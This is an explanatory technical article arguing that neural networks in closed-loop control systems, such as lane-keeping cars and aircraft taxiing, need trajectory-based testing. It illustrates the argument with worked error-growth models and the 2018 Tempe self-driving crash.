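# Why neural networks in closed-loop control need trajectory-based rather than single-point testing

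## Control loops, learned components and what a test is

Closed-loop control means steering a physical system by measuring what it does, computing a correction, applying it and measuring again. Thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots work this way. Some of these loops now use a neural network for part of the computation. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets so that the function fits a set of examples.

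Developers usually test a network on many separate inputs, comparing each output with a known answer and averaging the errors. In a trajectory-based test, they run the network on a series of inputs that follow one another in time, as they do in operation, and judge the run as a whole. Trajectory-based tests can expose failures caused by the control loop that tests on separate inputs miss.

### Once round the loop

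In a car that keeps itself in its lane, a camera behind the windscreen takes a picture ten times a second, and a neural network turns each picture into a steering command. A motor on the steering column, the actuator, then turns the wheels. The car keeps moving, so the camera takes its next picture from a slightly different place. At 20 metres per second, the car travels two metres between pictures. If it is pointing one degree to the left of the lane's direction, it also moves about 3.5 centimetres to the left, and the next picture shows that shift.

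Control engineers call the physical system the plant: here, the car on its road. The state of the plant is the set of variables that suffices, together with the commands and disturbances still to come, to predict its motion. For a simple model of a car these are its position in the lane, its heading and its speed. The tenth of a second is the sampling period, and feedback is the return of the plant's response to the controller as a new input. Let $k$ count the cycles, and write $x$ for the state, $y$ for the picture and $u$ for the command. Leaving out wind, glare and sensor noise, one turn of the loop is

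$$y_k = h(x_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k).$$

Here $h$ stands for the camera and the scene in front of it, $\pi$ for the network with whatever software surrounds it, and $f$ for the physics of the car. Putting the three together gives

$$y_{k+1} = h\big(f(x_k, \pi(y_k))\big),$$

so the network's present output helps to determine its next input. That dependence makes the loop closed. Now disconnect the network from the steering motor and let a human drive, or play the network a recording. It still computes a command for every picture and a tester can still score the commands, but they have no effect on the pictures that follow. This is an open-loop test.

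### Where the network sits

In many designs, the network handles only perception. The small road-following car in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses a network to convert each camera image into the two coordinates of a target point on the road ahead. A proportional controller, which multiplies an offset by a fixed factor, converts the horizontal coordinate into a steering angle, and motor controllers carry it out within set limits.

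Boeing's experimental TaxiNet has the same layout on a larger scale. It photographs the taxiway in front of an aircraft and estimates the cross-track error, which is the distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle to the centre line in degrees. A separate controller uses these estimates to steer. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, split the system into camera, network, controller and aircraft dynamics, and distinguish the true state $s$ from the network's estimate, $s_{est}$. The controller acts on $s_{est}$, while the aircraft moves according to $s$.

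A network can also act as the controller, taking in a few measurements of the state, such as position, speed and tilt, and returning an action. Engineers call such a function a policy and often train it by reinforcement learning, in which a training procedure tries out actions, usually on a simulated plant, and adjusts the network towards those that score highly. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), these methods can find highly effective controllers for complex systems, but relying on them may lead to unstable behaviour that ends in crashes. Instability is a property of the plant and the controller together over many cycles, so no single action shows, for example, that an oscillation is growing.

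At the far end of the range, a single network turns camera images into steering commands. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a small network built by Dean Pomerleau in 1989 that steered a vehicle on public roads. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA revived it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), using a network with nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable numbers. Their network takes an image from a single front camera and outputs $1/r$, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero on a straight road. They report that they could not clearly separate the layers that extract features from the layers that control.

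The network's place in the loop affects what a tester can use as the right answer. TaxiNet's estimates can be checked against the aircraft's actual distance from the centre line. A policy has no single right answer, because many different actions may keep the plant safe. A camera-to-steering network is usually compared with what the human driver did at that moment, which is only one of several acceptable commands. A network that differs from the driver by two degrees may be making a mistake or taking an equally good line through the bend.

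### What a test consists of

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, describes a test run as a unit of execution about which it makes sense to ask whether the software performed correctly. The tester gives the software an input. An oracle, which may be a person or a program, then examines the output, and possibly other information such as its timing, and judges the run a success or a failure. An oracle can report a failure when the software worked correctly, or miss a real failure.

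The definition does not specify how long a run is. A tester may restart the software for each run and let it work until a mission or a phase of a mission ends, or leave it running for a long time and count each natural unit, such as one response to one command, as a run. For a lane-keeping car, a run could cover one camera image or a whole trip.

Machine-learning practice normally uses single-point tests. Developers set aside some of their labelled examples, train the network on the rest, and then measure its errors on the examples they set aside. In each test, the input is one example, the run is one pass through the network, and the label serves as the oracle. The order of the examples does not affect the score. Some datasets have no order in time. For the images in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a simulator put a small wheeled robot, standing in for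 an aircraft, at random places on a taxiway and saved 5,500 images from the robot's camera.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, give the usual formula for steering networks. For $n$ images with recorded steering angles $\theta_i$ and predicted angles $\hat\theta_i$, the mean absolute error is

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\theta_i - \hat\theta_i\right|.$$

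Their three networks come from a public competition run by the online school Udacity, with 33,808 video frames for training and 5,614 for testing. The mean errors on the test frames were about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees, if the competition's angle scale is read as Ul Haq and colleagues read it. The error formula doesn't include a limit beyond which a car leaves the road, so someone has to set one separately before even averages that look this small can count as a pass or fail.

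An average also conceals how errors vary across inputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted TaxiNet's heading estimates for 11,108 test images into three classes. Their counts give 70 per cent correct overall, but 96 per cent for one true class and 52 per cent for another. An aircraft that spends its time in the weaker class benefits little from the high accuracy in the stronger one. Dividing the test set helps, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this for TaxiNet by treating bright and dark images separately. The resulting scores are more informative, but they still measure performance only at single points.

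The requirements on the aircraft, by contrast, apply to the whole of taxiing, from start to end. Boeing's team asked that the aircraft never leave the taxiway, which means a cross-track error of at most 8 metres, and that it never turn more than 35 degrees from the centre line. TaxiNet's mean absolute errors on the same images are 1.185 for cross-track error and 7.86 for heading error, but these averages are not enough to determine whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

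A closed-loop test puts the requirement itself into the oracle. Ul Haq and colleagues connected their networks to a driving simulator, let each one steer for a fixed time, and recorded the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. At 1.5 metres or more they counted a safety violation. All the parts of a test are present in both arrangements, with different contents:

| Part of the test | Held-out test set | Closed-loop run in a simulator |
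|---|---|---|
| Input | One labelled image | A scenario: road, weather, traffic, starting speed |
| Run | One pass through the network | The whole simulated drive |
| Oracle | The recorded steering angle | A limit on the distance from the lane centre |
| Verdict | An error in degrees, averaged over all images | Lane kept or lane left |

### Three premises

The case for testing control networks with trajectories rests on three premises about the loop:

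1. The inputs come in an order, and neighbouring inputs resemble one another.
2. The system has memory, so that the present input alone does not fix what happens next or what ought to happen.
3. The system's outputs shape its later inputs.

Each of these three properties weakens a single-point score, even without the other two. A program that only counts cars in a video stream doesn't influence the traffic and may keep no memory, but its inputs are still ordered. How much the score is weakened has to be worked out for each system through derivation and experiment, and it may differ between a slow aircraft on a wide taxiway and a fast car on a narrow road.

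Strigini and Littlewood note that successive sets of sensor readings in a flight control system are strongly correlated. Successive video frames are too. Bojarski and colleagues sampled their training video at ten frames a second because a higher rate would have added images too similar to be of much use. A test set of video frames therefore provides less evidence than the number of images suggests. The 5,614 Udacity test frames, recorded at 20 a second, cover less than five minutes of driving. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between the errors on two frames is multiplied by $\rho$ for each frame of separation. A mean over $n$ frames is then about as precise as a mean over $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent frames. With $\rho = 0.95$, the 5,614 test frames are equivalent to about 144 independent ones.

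A single-point score also discards the order of the errors, and more data cannot repair this. If the network gets ten of 1,000 consecutive pictures from the lane-keeping car badly wrong, it scores 99 per cent whether the ten are scattered over 100 seconds or follow directly on one another. When they are scattered, most are followed by a good command a tenth of a second later, but when they are consecutive, the car travels 20 metres on wrong commands.

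A control loop can have memory in the plant, in its ordinary software and in the neural network. A car that is already turning keeps turning for a while, and a single image does not show how fast it is turning, so the same image can call for different commands. The motor controllers in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* limit how quickly a command may change, so the movement they allow depends on the previous command. Chauffeur, one of the three steering networks that Ul Haq and colleagues tested, computes its steering angle from the previous 100 images, or five seconds of video at the competition's frame rate. Its error on one image is therefore undefined unless the preceding images are specified. Ul Haq and colleagues kept the test frames in their recorded order, which supplies the network with those images, but the mean error still counts every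 frame separately and the car's motion still comes from the human driver.

**Influence on later inputs.** A recorded test set contains pictures taken along the path a human driver steered. Once the network steers, its commands determine where the next picture is taken, and small errors can build up until the car reaches positions the human driver never visited. According to the National Academies, the usual assumption is that training and test data come from a single stationary probability distribution. A network in a closed loop can break that assumption even if the weather and the road stay the same.

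Bojarski and colleagues write that a network trained only on images from a human driver would let the car drift slowly off the road, because it must also learn to recover from mistakes. They therefore added images that showed the car off-centre or at an angle, each paired with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds. For testing, they built a simulator that starts from recorded video, sends each command to a model of the vehicle, and warps the next frame to match the simulated car's new position. Whenever the car strays more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts a human intervention and resets its position.

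Their score counts each intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so ten interventions in a 600-second drive give 90 per cent autonomy. Two networks with the same mean error per image can differ widely on this measure. However, each excursion ends with a reset at one metre, just as it becomes dangerous, so the tester never learns whether the network would have recovered from there.

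## What counts as one input: a point, a sequence or a trajectory

A recording of 100 camera frames counts as 100 tests if a tester scores each frame by itself, but as one test if the tester plays the frames in order and judges the whole series. The right way to count depends on what determines the software's output.

Strigini and Littlewood define an input case as a set of values for one test run, covering every variable that affects the software's behaviour and that the testers control. It should include everything relevant in the software's surroundings and in its own memory, so that the same input case always produces the same output unless someone changes the program. If two runs on apparently the same input give different outputs, some variable is missing from the description, perhaps memory contents left over from another program or a queue of other jobs that delayed the result past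 its deadline. A single image is not a complete input case for Chauffeur, the steering network that uses the previous 100 images, because two drives can end on identical images and produce different steering angles.

If a program receives all its information at the start, its input case is a list of values. An input case for a vending machine must also give the order of the inputs, because the buyer chooses first and inserts coins afterwards. A control program reads the same variables in every cycle, so its input case must contain a series of values for each variable.

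### One run as a point in 200 dimensions

In Strigini and Littlewood's example, a control program reads two variables in each frame, a frame being one cycle of reading and computing, and a test run lasts 100 frames. If the variables are, say, a temperature $a$ and a pressure $b$, the input case is

$$(a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, \ldots, a_{100}, b_{100}).$$

One frame is a point in a plane with temperature on one axis and pressure on the other. The run is a path through 100 such points. This path is a trajectory, which is the series of values that the input and state variables take while the software operates. The run is also a single point in a space of 200 dimensions, one for each temperature or pressure value.

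The space of possible runs is far larger than the space of possible frames. Suppose each of the two variables can take only ten values. A tester could try all 100 possible frames in an afternoon, but a run of 100 frames has $100^{100} = 10^{200}$ possibilities. Most of these could never occur, because a temperature cannot jump from the bottom of its range to the top within one frame. Even if each variable can only stay where it is or move one step up or down per frame, up to $100 \times 9^{99}$ runs remain, or about $3 \times 10^{96}$.

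Reliability engineers have also moved from single inputs to trajectories. An older model represents a program as an urn with one ball for each possible input, white if the program handles the input correctly and black if it fails. Tal, McCollin and Bendell, in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*, keep the urn but let each ball represent a whole trajectory of inputs or a whole mission. A random draw then selects the input values, their order and timing, and the length of the mission.

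Timing can matter even when the values and their order are right. Strigini and Littlewood describe a program that picks one message from those waiting. If a simulator runs more slowly than the real plant, fewer messages are waiting at any moment, and the program may pick a different one.

### Starting from reset or from a chosen state

Many control programs keep a memory. Write $m_k$ for its contents in cycle $k$, with $y_k$ for the input and $u_k$ for the command as before. Then

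$$u_k = \pi(y_k, m_k), \qquad m_{k+1} = g(m_k, y_k),$$

where $g$ is the rule that updates the memory. Applying the update rule repeatedly removes every memory value except the initial one:

$$u_k = F_k(m_0, y_0, y_1, \ldots, y_k).$$

The command therefore depends on the starting memory and on the whole sequence of inputs so far. Strigini and Littlewood give two ways of supplying them. The tester can reset the memory to the initial values in the program's specification and then feed in a sequence, so the input case is the sequence alone. Or the tester can first load other values into the memory to imitate an earlier period of operation, so the input case is those values and the sequence that follows.

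Resetting the software is simple, and realistic inputs then lead only to states that it can reach in use. But a fault that appears only after an hour of operation takes an hour to expose. Loading a state avoids this wait, but the state may combine values that could never occur together. This risk is serious for a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers forward from each input to the next. The individual numbers usually have no plain meaning, so it is difficult for a tester to compose a realistic list by hand, but the tester can save one during a real run and restore it later. For a telephone exchange, whose state includes calls in progress and billing records, Strigini and Littlewood suggest that running it under load for a while may be the best way to reach a realistic state.

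How long a starting value affects the memory depends on how the memory is updated. If a filter smooths a noisy measurement by the rule $m_{k+1} = 0.9\,m_k + 0.1\,y_k$, a fraction $0.9^k$ of its starting value remains after $k$ cycles. That fraction drops below 1 per cent after 44 cycles, or 4.4 seconds at ten cycles a second. A counter that only goes up never loses its starting value, so if the tester sets it wrongly, it stays wrong for the whole run.

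### Three kinds of dependence

Input order, the system's memory and the influence of its outputs are separate kinds of dependence, and a test may cover some but miss others.

Whether the series $y_0, y_1, y_2, \ldots$ varies with time depends only on the series itself, not on whether the software uses its order.

The outputs depend on history if they depend on the memory $m_k$. This is true of recurrent networks, of smoothing filters, and of object trackers, which link detections in successive frames into the path of one object. The correct output can also depend on history when the actual output does not, as with the turning car.

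Finally, in a closed loop the inputs depend on the system's own outputs, through the plant's motion $f$ and the sensors $h$.

These properties can occur separately. Software that transcribes a recorded speech takes input that varies with time, and its output depends on earlier input, but it doesn't affect the speaker. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees needs no memory, yet its output affects the temperatures it will measure later.

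### What a replay leaves out

A replayed trajectory is a series of inputs $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$ fixed before the test begins, so $y_k = r_k$ in every cycle. The inputs vary with time as they did in operation, and the memory develops as $m_{k+1} = g(m_k, r_k)$, so a replay can expose a filter that responds too slowly or a tracker that loses an object. But it cannot test how the network's outputs affect its later inputs, because the next input is $r_{k+1}$ even if the network has just steered towards a ditch. That requires a closed-loop trajectory, in which the network acts on a real or simulated plant. The tester then chooses only the starting conditions and the outside disturbances, such as wind, and the run generates the inputs.

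Suppose a network is tested by replaying a recorded drive, and that its own drive would begin in the same state and face the same disturbances. If the network's first command equals the recorded driver's, the plant moves to the same next state, so the next recorded input is the one the network would have received. The same holds for every later cycle until the two commands differ. After that, the recording shows the consequences of the driver's commands, and the network's commands might have led to different states.

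*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), which evaluates a driving controller, expresses this difference in notation. For a scenario $\omega$, $\xi_\omega^{\star}$ is the car's recorded path and $\xi_\omega^{\pi}$ is its path under a controller $\pi$. Replay is a controller, $\pi_\star$, for which the two paths are the same. The other road users in these tests react to the car, so a controller that takes the car off the recorded path also changes their behaviour.

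The same difficulty arises when new control software is tested on a working industrial plant. In a method that Strigini and Littlewood describe, the new software receives live sensor readings while the old software continues to run the plant, so the test is open-loop. The readings are realistic, but they come from trajectories produced under the old software. If the new software aims at more efficient control, the plant will follow different trajectories once that software takes over.

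A replay can also hold constant the quantity a tester wants to measure. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through highway roadworks, compares two driving planners in a reactive simulator. Their overall scores differed by only 0.02, but one drove more aggressively and completed more of the route, while the other committed proportionally fewer infractions. In a replay, the recording determines how far the car gets, so the difference in route completion could not have appeared.

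Researchers also use the word "trajectory" for a planner's output, a proposed path for the next few seconds. *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes the usual open-loop measures as comparing these predicted trajectories with the ones an expert drove. Scoring each predicted path alone is still a single-point test, because the car never follows the path.

Simulators can run tests in open or closed loop. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds a recorded drive and does both. In its open-loop mode, the car follows the recorded path frame by frame. In its closed-loop mode, a version of DAVE-2, the camera-to-steering network of Bojarski and colleagues, steers from simulated images. *DriveE2E* (2025) closes the loop only partly. Its simulator generates new observations as the tested car moves, but the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. If the car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the vehicle behind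 it will not slow down in response.

In closed-loop simulation, the trajectory depends on the simulator as well as the network. *RECAST* (2026) reports that the same planner had a no-collision rate of 22.2 per cent with one method of drawing the other cars and 63.0 per cent with another. The method of drawing the background and the rule for placing the other cars were the same in both tests. A collision in such a test may therefore come from $h$, the simulated camera and scene, rather than from $\pi$, the network.

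### Shuffling the frames

Shuffling the scored frames doesn't change averages such as the mean absolute error, nor does it change the median, the largest error or the histogram of errors. But whether a run was safe can depend on the order in which the errors occurred.

Two pedestrian detectors that work at ten frames a second can each miss a pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames but pose different risks. A car may cope with a short gap in detection but not with a two-second gap, which is 20 misses in a row. If one detector's misses are independent, the probability that 20 given successive frames are all misses is $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$. If the other's misses come in bursts of 20, a rate of 1 per cent means one burst in every 2,000 frames. The car then fails to detect pedestrians for two seconds about every 200 seconds, and travels 40 metres each time at 20 metres per second. Both detectors score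 99 per cent because the score doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

A simple model covers the cases in between. Let $p = 0.01$ be the overall miss rate and $q$ the probability that the frame after a miss is also a miss. A burst then lasts $1/(1-q)$ frames on average, so a new burst begins in a fraction $p(1-q)$ of all frames. A burst lasts at least 20 frames with probability $q^{19}$, so bursts that long begin at a rate of $p(1-q)q^{19}$ per frame.

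| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a burst | Average time between blind spells of at least two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent misses) | 1.01 frames | About $3 \times 10^{31}$ years |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | About 121 days |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | About 12 minutes |
| 0.95 | 20 frames | About 9 minutes |

Every row has the same 99 per cent score. To estimate $q$, a tester needs only the frames in their recorded order, so a replay is enough.

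Whether a car exceeds a limit on its distance from the lane centre depends on the order of its steering errors, even though shuffling the recorded distances would not change the largest one. Suppose steering errors point the car one degree to the left in 50 cycles and one degree to the right in 50 others. At two metres per cycle, each error moves the car 3.5 centimetres sideways. If left and right alternate, the car never gets more than 3.5 centimetres from its original line. If all the left errors come first, it gets about 1.75 metres away, beyond the 1.5 metres at which Ul Haq and colleagues counted a safety violation. The mean absolute error is one degree in both cases, and this calculation leaves out any growth of the errors through feedback.

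For some purposes, the tester needs only an average failure rate. Strigini and Littlewood imagine a spacecraft that loses one photograph, and its revenue, in each frame in which its program fails. The average failure rate gives the expected loss. If a single failure would end the mission, the owner needs to know the time until the first burst of failures begins. If the spacecraft's inertia protects it during a short burst, both the frequency and the duration of bursts matter. Inertia similarly protects a car against a single bad steering command, but only while the car stays in its lane.

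### Networks without memory, stacked frames and slow plants

Many networks compute their output from the present input alone. For such a network, one image is a complete input case, and a single-point test establishes what the network computes for that image wherever it occurs in a run. For the whole loop, an input case consists of the plant's starting state and the disturbances during the run. The images are results of the run, and listing them can take far more numbers than describing the input case. A hundred greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels contain a million numbers. If three numbers give a car's starting position, heading and speed, and one more per cycle gives the crosswind, 103 numbers determine the same run for a given road, scene and model of the car.

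Some designs give a network without memory a stack of the last $w$ frames. Each stack is one point in a larger space, so two variables over five frames make a point in ten dimensions. A tester can shuffle the stacks and score each one alone, as long as the frames inside each stack stay in order. This covers any effect of past frames on the network's output, because the network sees only the last $w$ frames. Scoring stacks alone doesn't show how long an error lasts, though. Successive stacks share all but one of their frames, so a single frame ruined by glare is part of $w$ successive inputs, which for Chauffeur means 100 inputs, or five seconds. The network's own steering also affects the frames that enter the stack. At ten frames a second, a five-frame stack contains no frames from before the network took over once half a second has passed.

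Single-point testing is less suited to a slowly changing plant than it seems, because a network without memory usually gives similar answers to similar readings and so tends to repeat its mistakes. One wrong command to the heater of a large water tank barely changes the temperature if a correct command follows. But suppose the network fails whenever the temperature is in a band half a degree wide, and the temperature drifts through the band at 0.01 degrees a second. The network then gives wrong commands for 50 seconds. Strigini and Littlewood use the term "failure region" for a set of inputs on which a program fails. If the region is connected, one failure suggests that the trajectory has entered it and that the next frame is likely to fail too.

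Other variables, such as the wear of a car's tyres on a ten-minute drive, change so slowly that they are effectively constant during a run. The tester can set the level of wear as part of the starting state and vary it between runs, without specifying values for it along the trajectory.

Testers can sometimes divide a long sequence into short input cases. Strigini and Littlewood describe testers who treat successive calls through a telephone exchange as independent, because the details of one call seem unlikely to affect whether the next one fails. This assumption needs support, such as a design inspection showing that the end of each call erases its effects on some data structure. Testers can't separate the frames of a drive in this way, because the car's position and speed carry over from one frame to the next. They may be able to treat separate trips as independent, if the software resets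 between trips and nothing else important carries over.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second), with a human operator in the driver's seat. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to establish how its software had classified her and predicted her path.

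The software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that label and place, and from the tracking history, which was the series of positions where the system had already detected the object. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. If the new label was "other", the object had no goal either, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

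| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, unchanged | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change; along the left lane when the label held |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, unchanged | Along the left lane |
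| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The pedestrian was crossing the road throughout. Her successive positions showed this, but the software stopped using them each time it changed her label. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classed her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

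A single-point test would have counted the incorrect labels and ignored their order. The count would have been the same if all the "vehicle" labels had come first, then all the "other" labels and then all the "bicycle" labels, but the software would have discarded the history far less often. Accuracy on single frames mattered because a steady, correct label would have preserved the history. However, the software discarded the history only when the label changed from one frame to another, so a tester needed at least a sequence to observe the effect.

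The lost history was one of several factors in the crash. The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and when it consistently labelled an object a "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that the object would travel along the lane. It also suppressed braking for one second after detecting the emergency. Uber had disabled Volvo's own automatic braking during self-driving. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact.

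The car changed speed and course little in response to the pedestrian until the last moments, so a replay can reproduce this failure of path prediction. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later ran a simulation that fed the sensor data from the crash to its September 2018 software, which keeps an object's tracking history when its label changes. The company reported that the new version classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version also allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, among other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

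The recorded data match what the new software would have received only until that software brakes. After that, the recorded car continues at over 40 miles per hour, while a car running the new software would have slowed down. Uber's further conclusion, that the new software would have prevented the crash, also requires calculating how the car would have moved. Four seconds before impact, the car was nearly 80 metres away. Stopping within that distance takes a deceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared, roughly a third of the 7 that the old software allowed.

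## How feedback turns small errors into failures

When the steering network in the lane-keeping car points it one degree to the left for one cycle, the car ends up 3.5 centimetres off its line. Depending on the loop, the car may then come back to its line, stay at that offset or drift further away, but the score for that one command is the same in each case.

Small errors can add up over many cycles, and late corrections can set off an oscillation. An early error can also carry the plant into states where the network is less accurate. A short equation reproduces each of these mechanisms.

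### Errors that add up

Let $e_t$ be the car's distance in metres from its proper line in cycle $t$. Suppose the network's error pushes the car one centimetre to the left in every cycle, and the rest of the loop multiplies the existing offset by a factor $a$:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + 0.01, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

If the controller removes a tenth of any offset per cycle, $a = 0.9$. If nothing corrects the offset, $a = 1$. The factor exceeds 1 if the plant tends to move away from its proper path and the correction is too weak, or if the correction goes the wrong way. Substituting the equation into itself gives

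$$e_T = 0.01\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}) = 0.01\,\frac{1 - a^T}{1 - a} \quad (a \neq 1),$$

and $e_T = 0.01\,T$ when $a = 1$.

| Factor $a$ | Offset after 20 cycles | After 50 cycles | After 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.05 | 0.33 m | 2.1 m | 26 m |

In every row, the network's error is one centimetre per cycle, and at ten cycles a second, 100 cycles take ten seconds. With $a = 0.9$, the car settles ten centimetres to one side, and few passengers would notice. With $a = 1$, it is a metre off after 100 cycles and will pass the 1.5-metre limit of Ul Haq and colleagues five seconds later. With $a = 1.05$, it passes that limit in cycle 44. The 26 metres at cycle 100 is not a realistic prediction, because the car would have left the road by then and the equation would no longer apply.

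A perception network can produce the first row exactly. Suppose it always reports the car's offset as ten centimetres less than its true value, and a separate controller removes a tenth of the reported offset per cycle. Then, with offsets in metres, $e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.1\,(e_t - 0.1) = 0.9\,e_t + 0.01$, and the car settles where the reported offset is zero, ten centimetres from the true line.

The case $a = 1$ is common in robotics. *SegDiff* (2026), which analyses networks that guide robot arms, calls it marginally stable and derives the same linear growth.

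The signs of the errors matter as well as their size. Suppose each error is still one centimetre, and a coin toss decides whether it pushes the car left or right. After 100 cycles the mean absolute error is still one centimetre, but the typical offset (the root mean square) is about 2 centimetres for $a = 0.9$, 10 centimetres for $a = 1$ and 4.1 metres for $a = 1.05$.

### Corrections that come late

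Cameras, networks and motors all take time. Suppose the correction in cycle $t$ is proportional to the offset one cycle earlier:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1},$$

where $k$ is the strength of the correction. Trying a solution of the form $x_t = z^t$ gives $z^2 - z + k = 0$, so

$$z = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4k}}{2}.$$

For $k$ between 0 and 1/4, both roots are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the offset dies away without oscillating. Above 1/4, the roots are a complex conjugate pair whose product is $k$, so each has modulus $\sqrt{k}$. The car then swings from side to side, and the size of the swing changes by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ per control cycle, so it shrinks if $k$ is below 1 and grows if $k$ is above 1.

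Suppose the designers wanted $k = 0.9$, but one trained network has $k = 0.7$ and another has $k = 1.1$. For any offset within 0.1 metres of zero, either network's correction differs from the intended one by at most $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. If the tester draws offsets evenly from that range, both networks have a mean absolute error of 0.01. The table also shows the case without the delay, when $x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t$.

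| Correction strength $k$ | Largest error in a command | Without delay, each cycle multiplies the offset by | With one cycle of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.3 | The swing halves every 3.9 cycles |
| 0.9 (intended) | 0 | 0.1 | The swing halves every 13.2 cycles |
| 1.1 | 0.02 | −0.1 | The swing doubles every 14.5 cycles |

With $k = 1.1$, a swing of one centimetre grows to ten centimetres in about 48 cycles, or 4.8 seconds. The network with $k = 0.7$ has the same point error but damps the swing faster than the intended design does. In this example, correcting too weakly is harmless, while correcting too strongly by the same amount makes the swing grow. The reverse could be true on a plant that needs strong correction.

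Delay can also come from the computer that runs the network. A network with $k = 1.1$ works well if its commands arrive on time, but the same network on a slower computer can make the car oscillate. Its test-set score is the same on both computers unless the tester also checks the timing.

An engineer can find this fault from single outputs by combining them with a model of the loop, but averaging the errors discards the information needed. From the outputs at two offsets, such as five centimetres to the left and five to the right, the engineer can calculate $k = 1.1$. With that value, the equation with the delay predicts a growing swing.

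### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

A network is usually most accurate in states like those in its training data, but its own commands can move the plant away from those states. The resulting difference between training inputs and inputs in use is a form of distribution shift.

Take the loop with $a = 0.9$ again. Suppose the training and test images all come from within five centimetres of the proper line, and the network's error there is one centimetre per cycle. Further out, its error grows with distance, to $0.01 + 0.2\,(e - 0.05)$. Inside the familiar band the old equation holds. Outside it,

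$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t + 0.01 + 0.2\,(e_t - 0.05) = 1.1\,e_t.$$

The car leaves the familiar band in cycle 7. Its offset then grows by 10 per cent per cycle and passes 1.5 metres in cycle 43. In the first example, with the same loop and the same test error, the car settled at an offset of ten centimetres. If the familiar band had extended 12 centimetres to each side, the car would have settled inside it and never reached the offsets where the network performs poorly.

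The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence in driving networks, where it can end with the car off its route or in a collision. In one response to this problem, ChauffeurNet's developers added artificially disturbed driving situations to the training data, much as Bojarski and colleagues added off-centre images. ChauffeurNet is a different system from the Chauffeur network that Ul Haq and colleagues tested.

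### How much one mistake can cost

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how much feedback can amplify small errors. Imitation learning means training a network to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings of what the expert did. In the paper's analysis, a run lasts $T$ steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The network disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, and a held-out test set measures this fraction.

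To derive their bound, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability of a mistake at step $t$ in the states that the expert reaches at that step. The average of these probabilities is $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $\varepsilon T$. Until its first mistake, the network follows the expert exactly. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the network may be in states that no expert visited, and $\varepsilon$ places no limit on its errors there. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most $T$. Summing over all steps gives

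$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,T \;=\; \varepsilon T^2.$$

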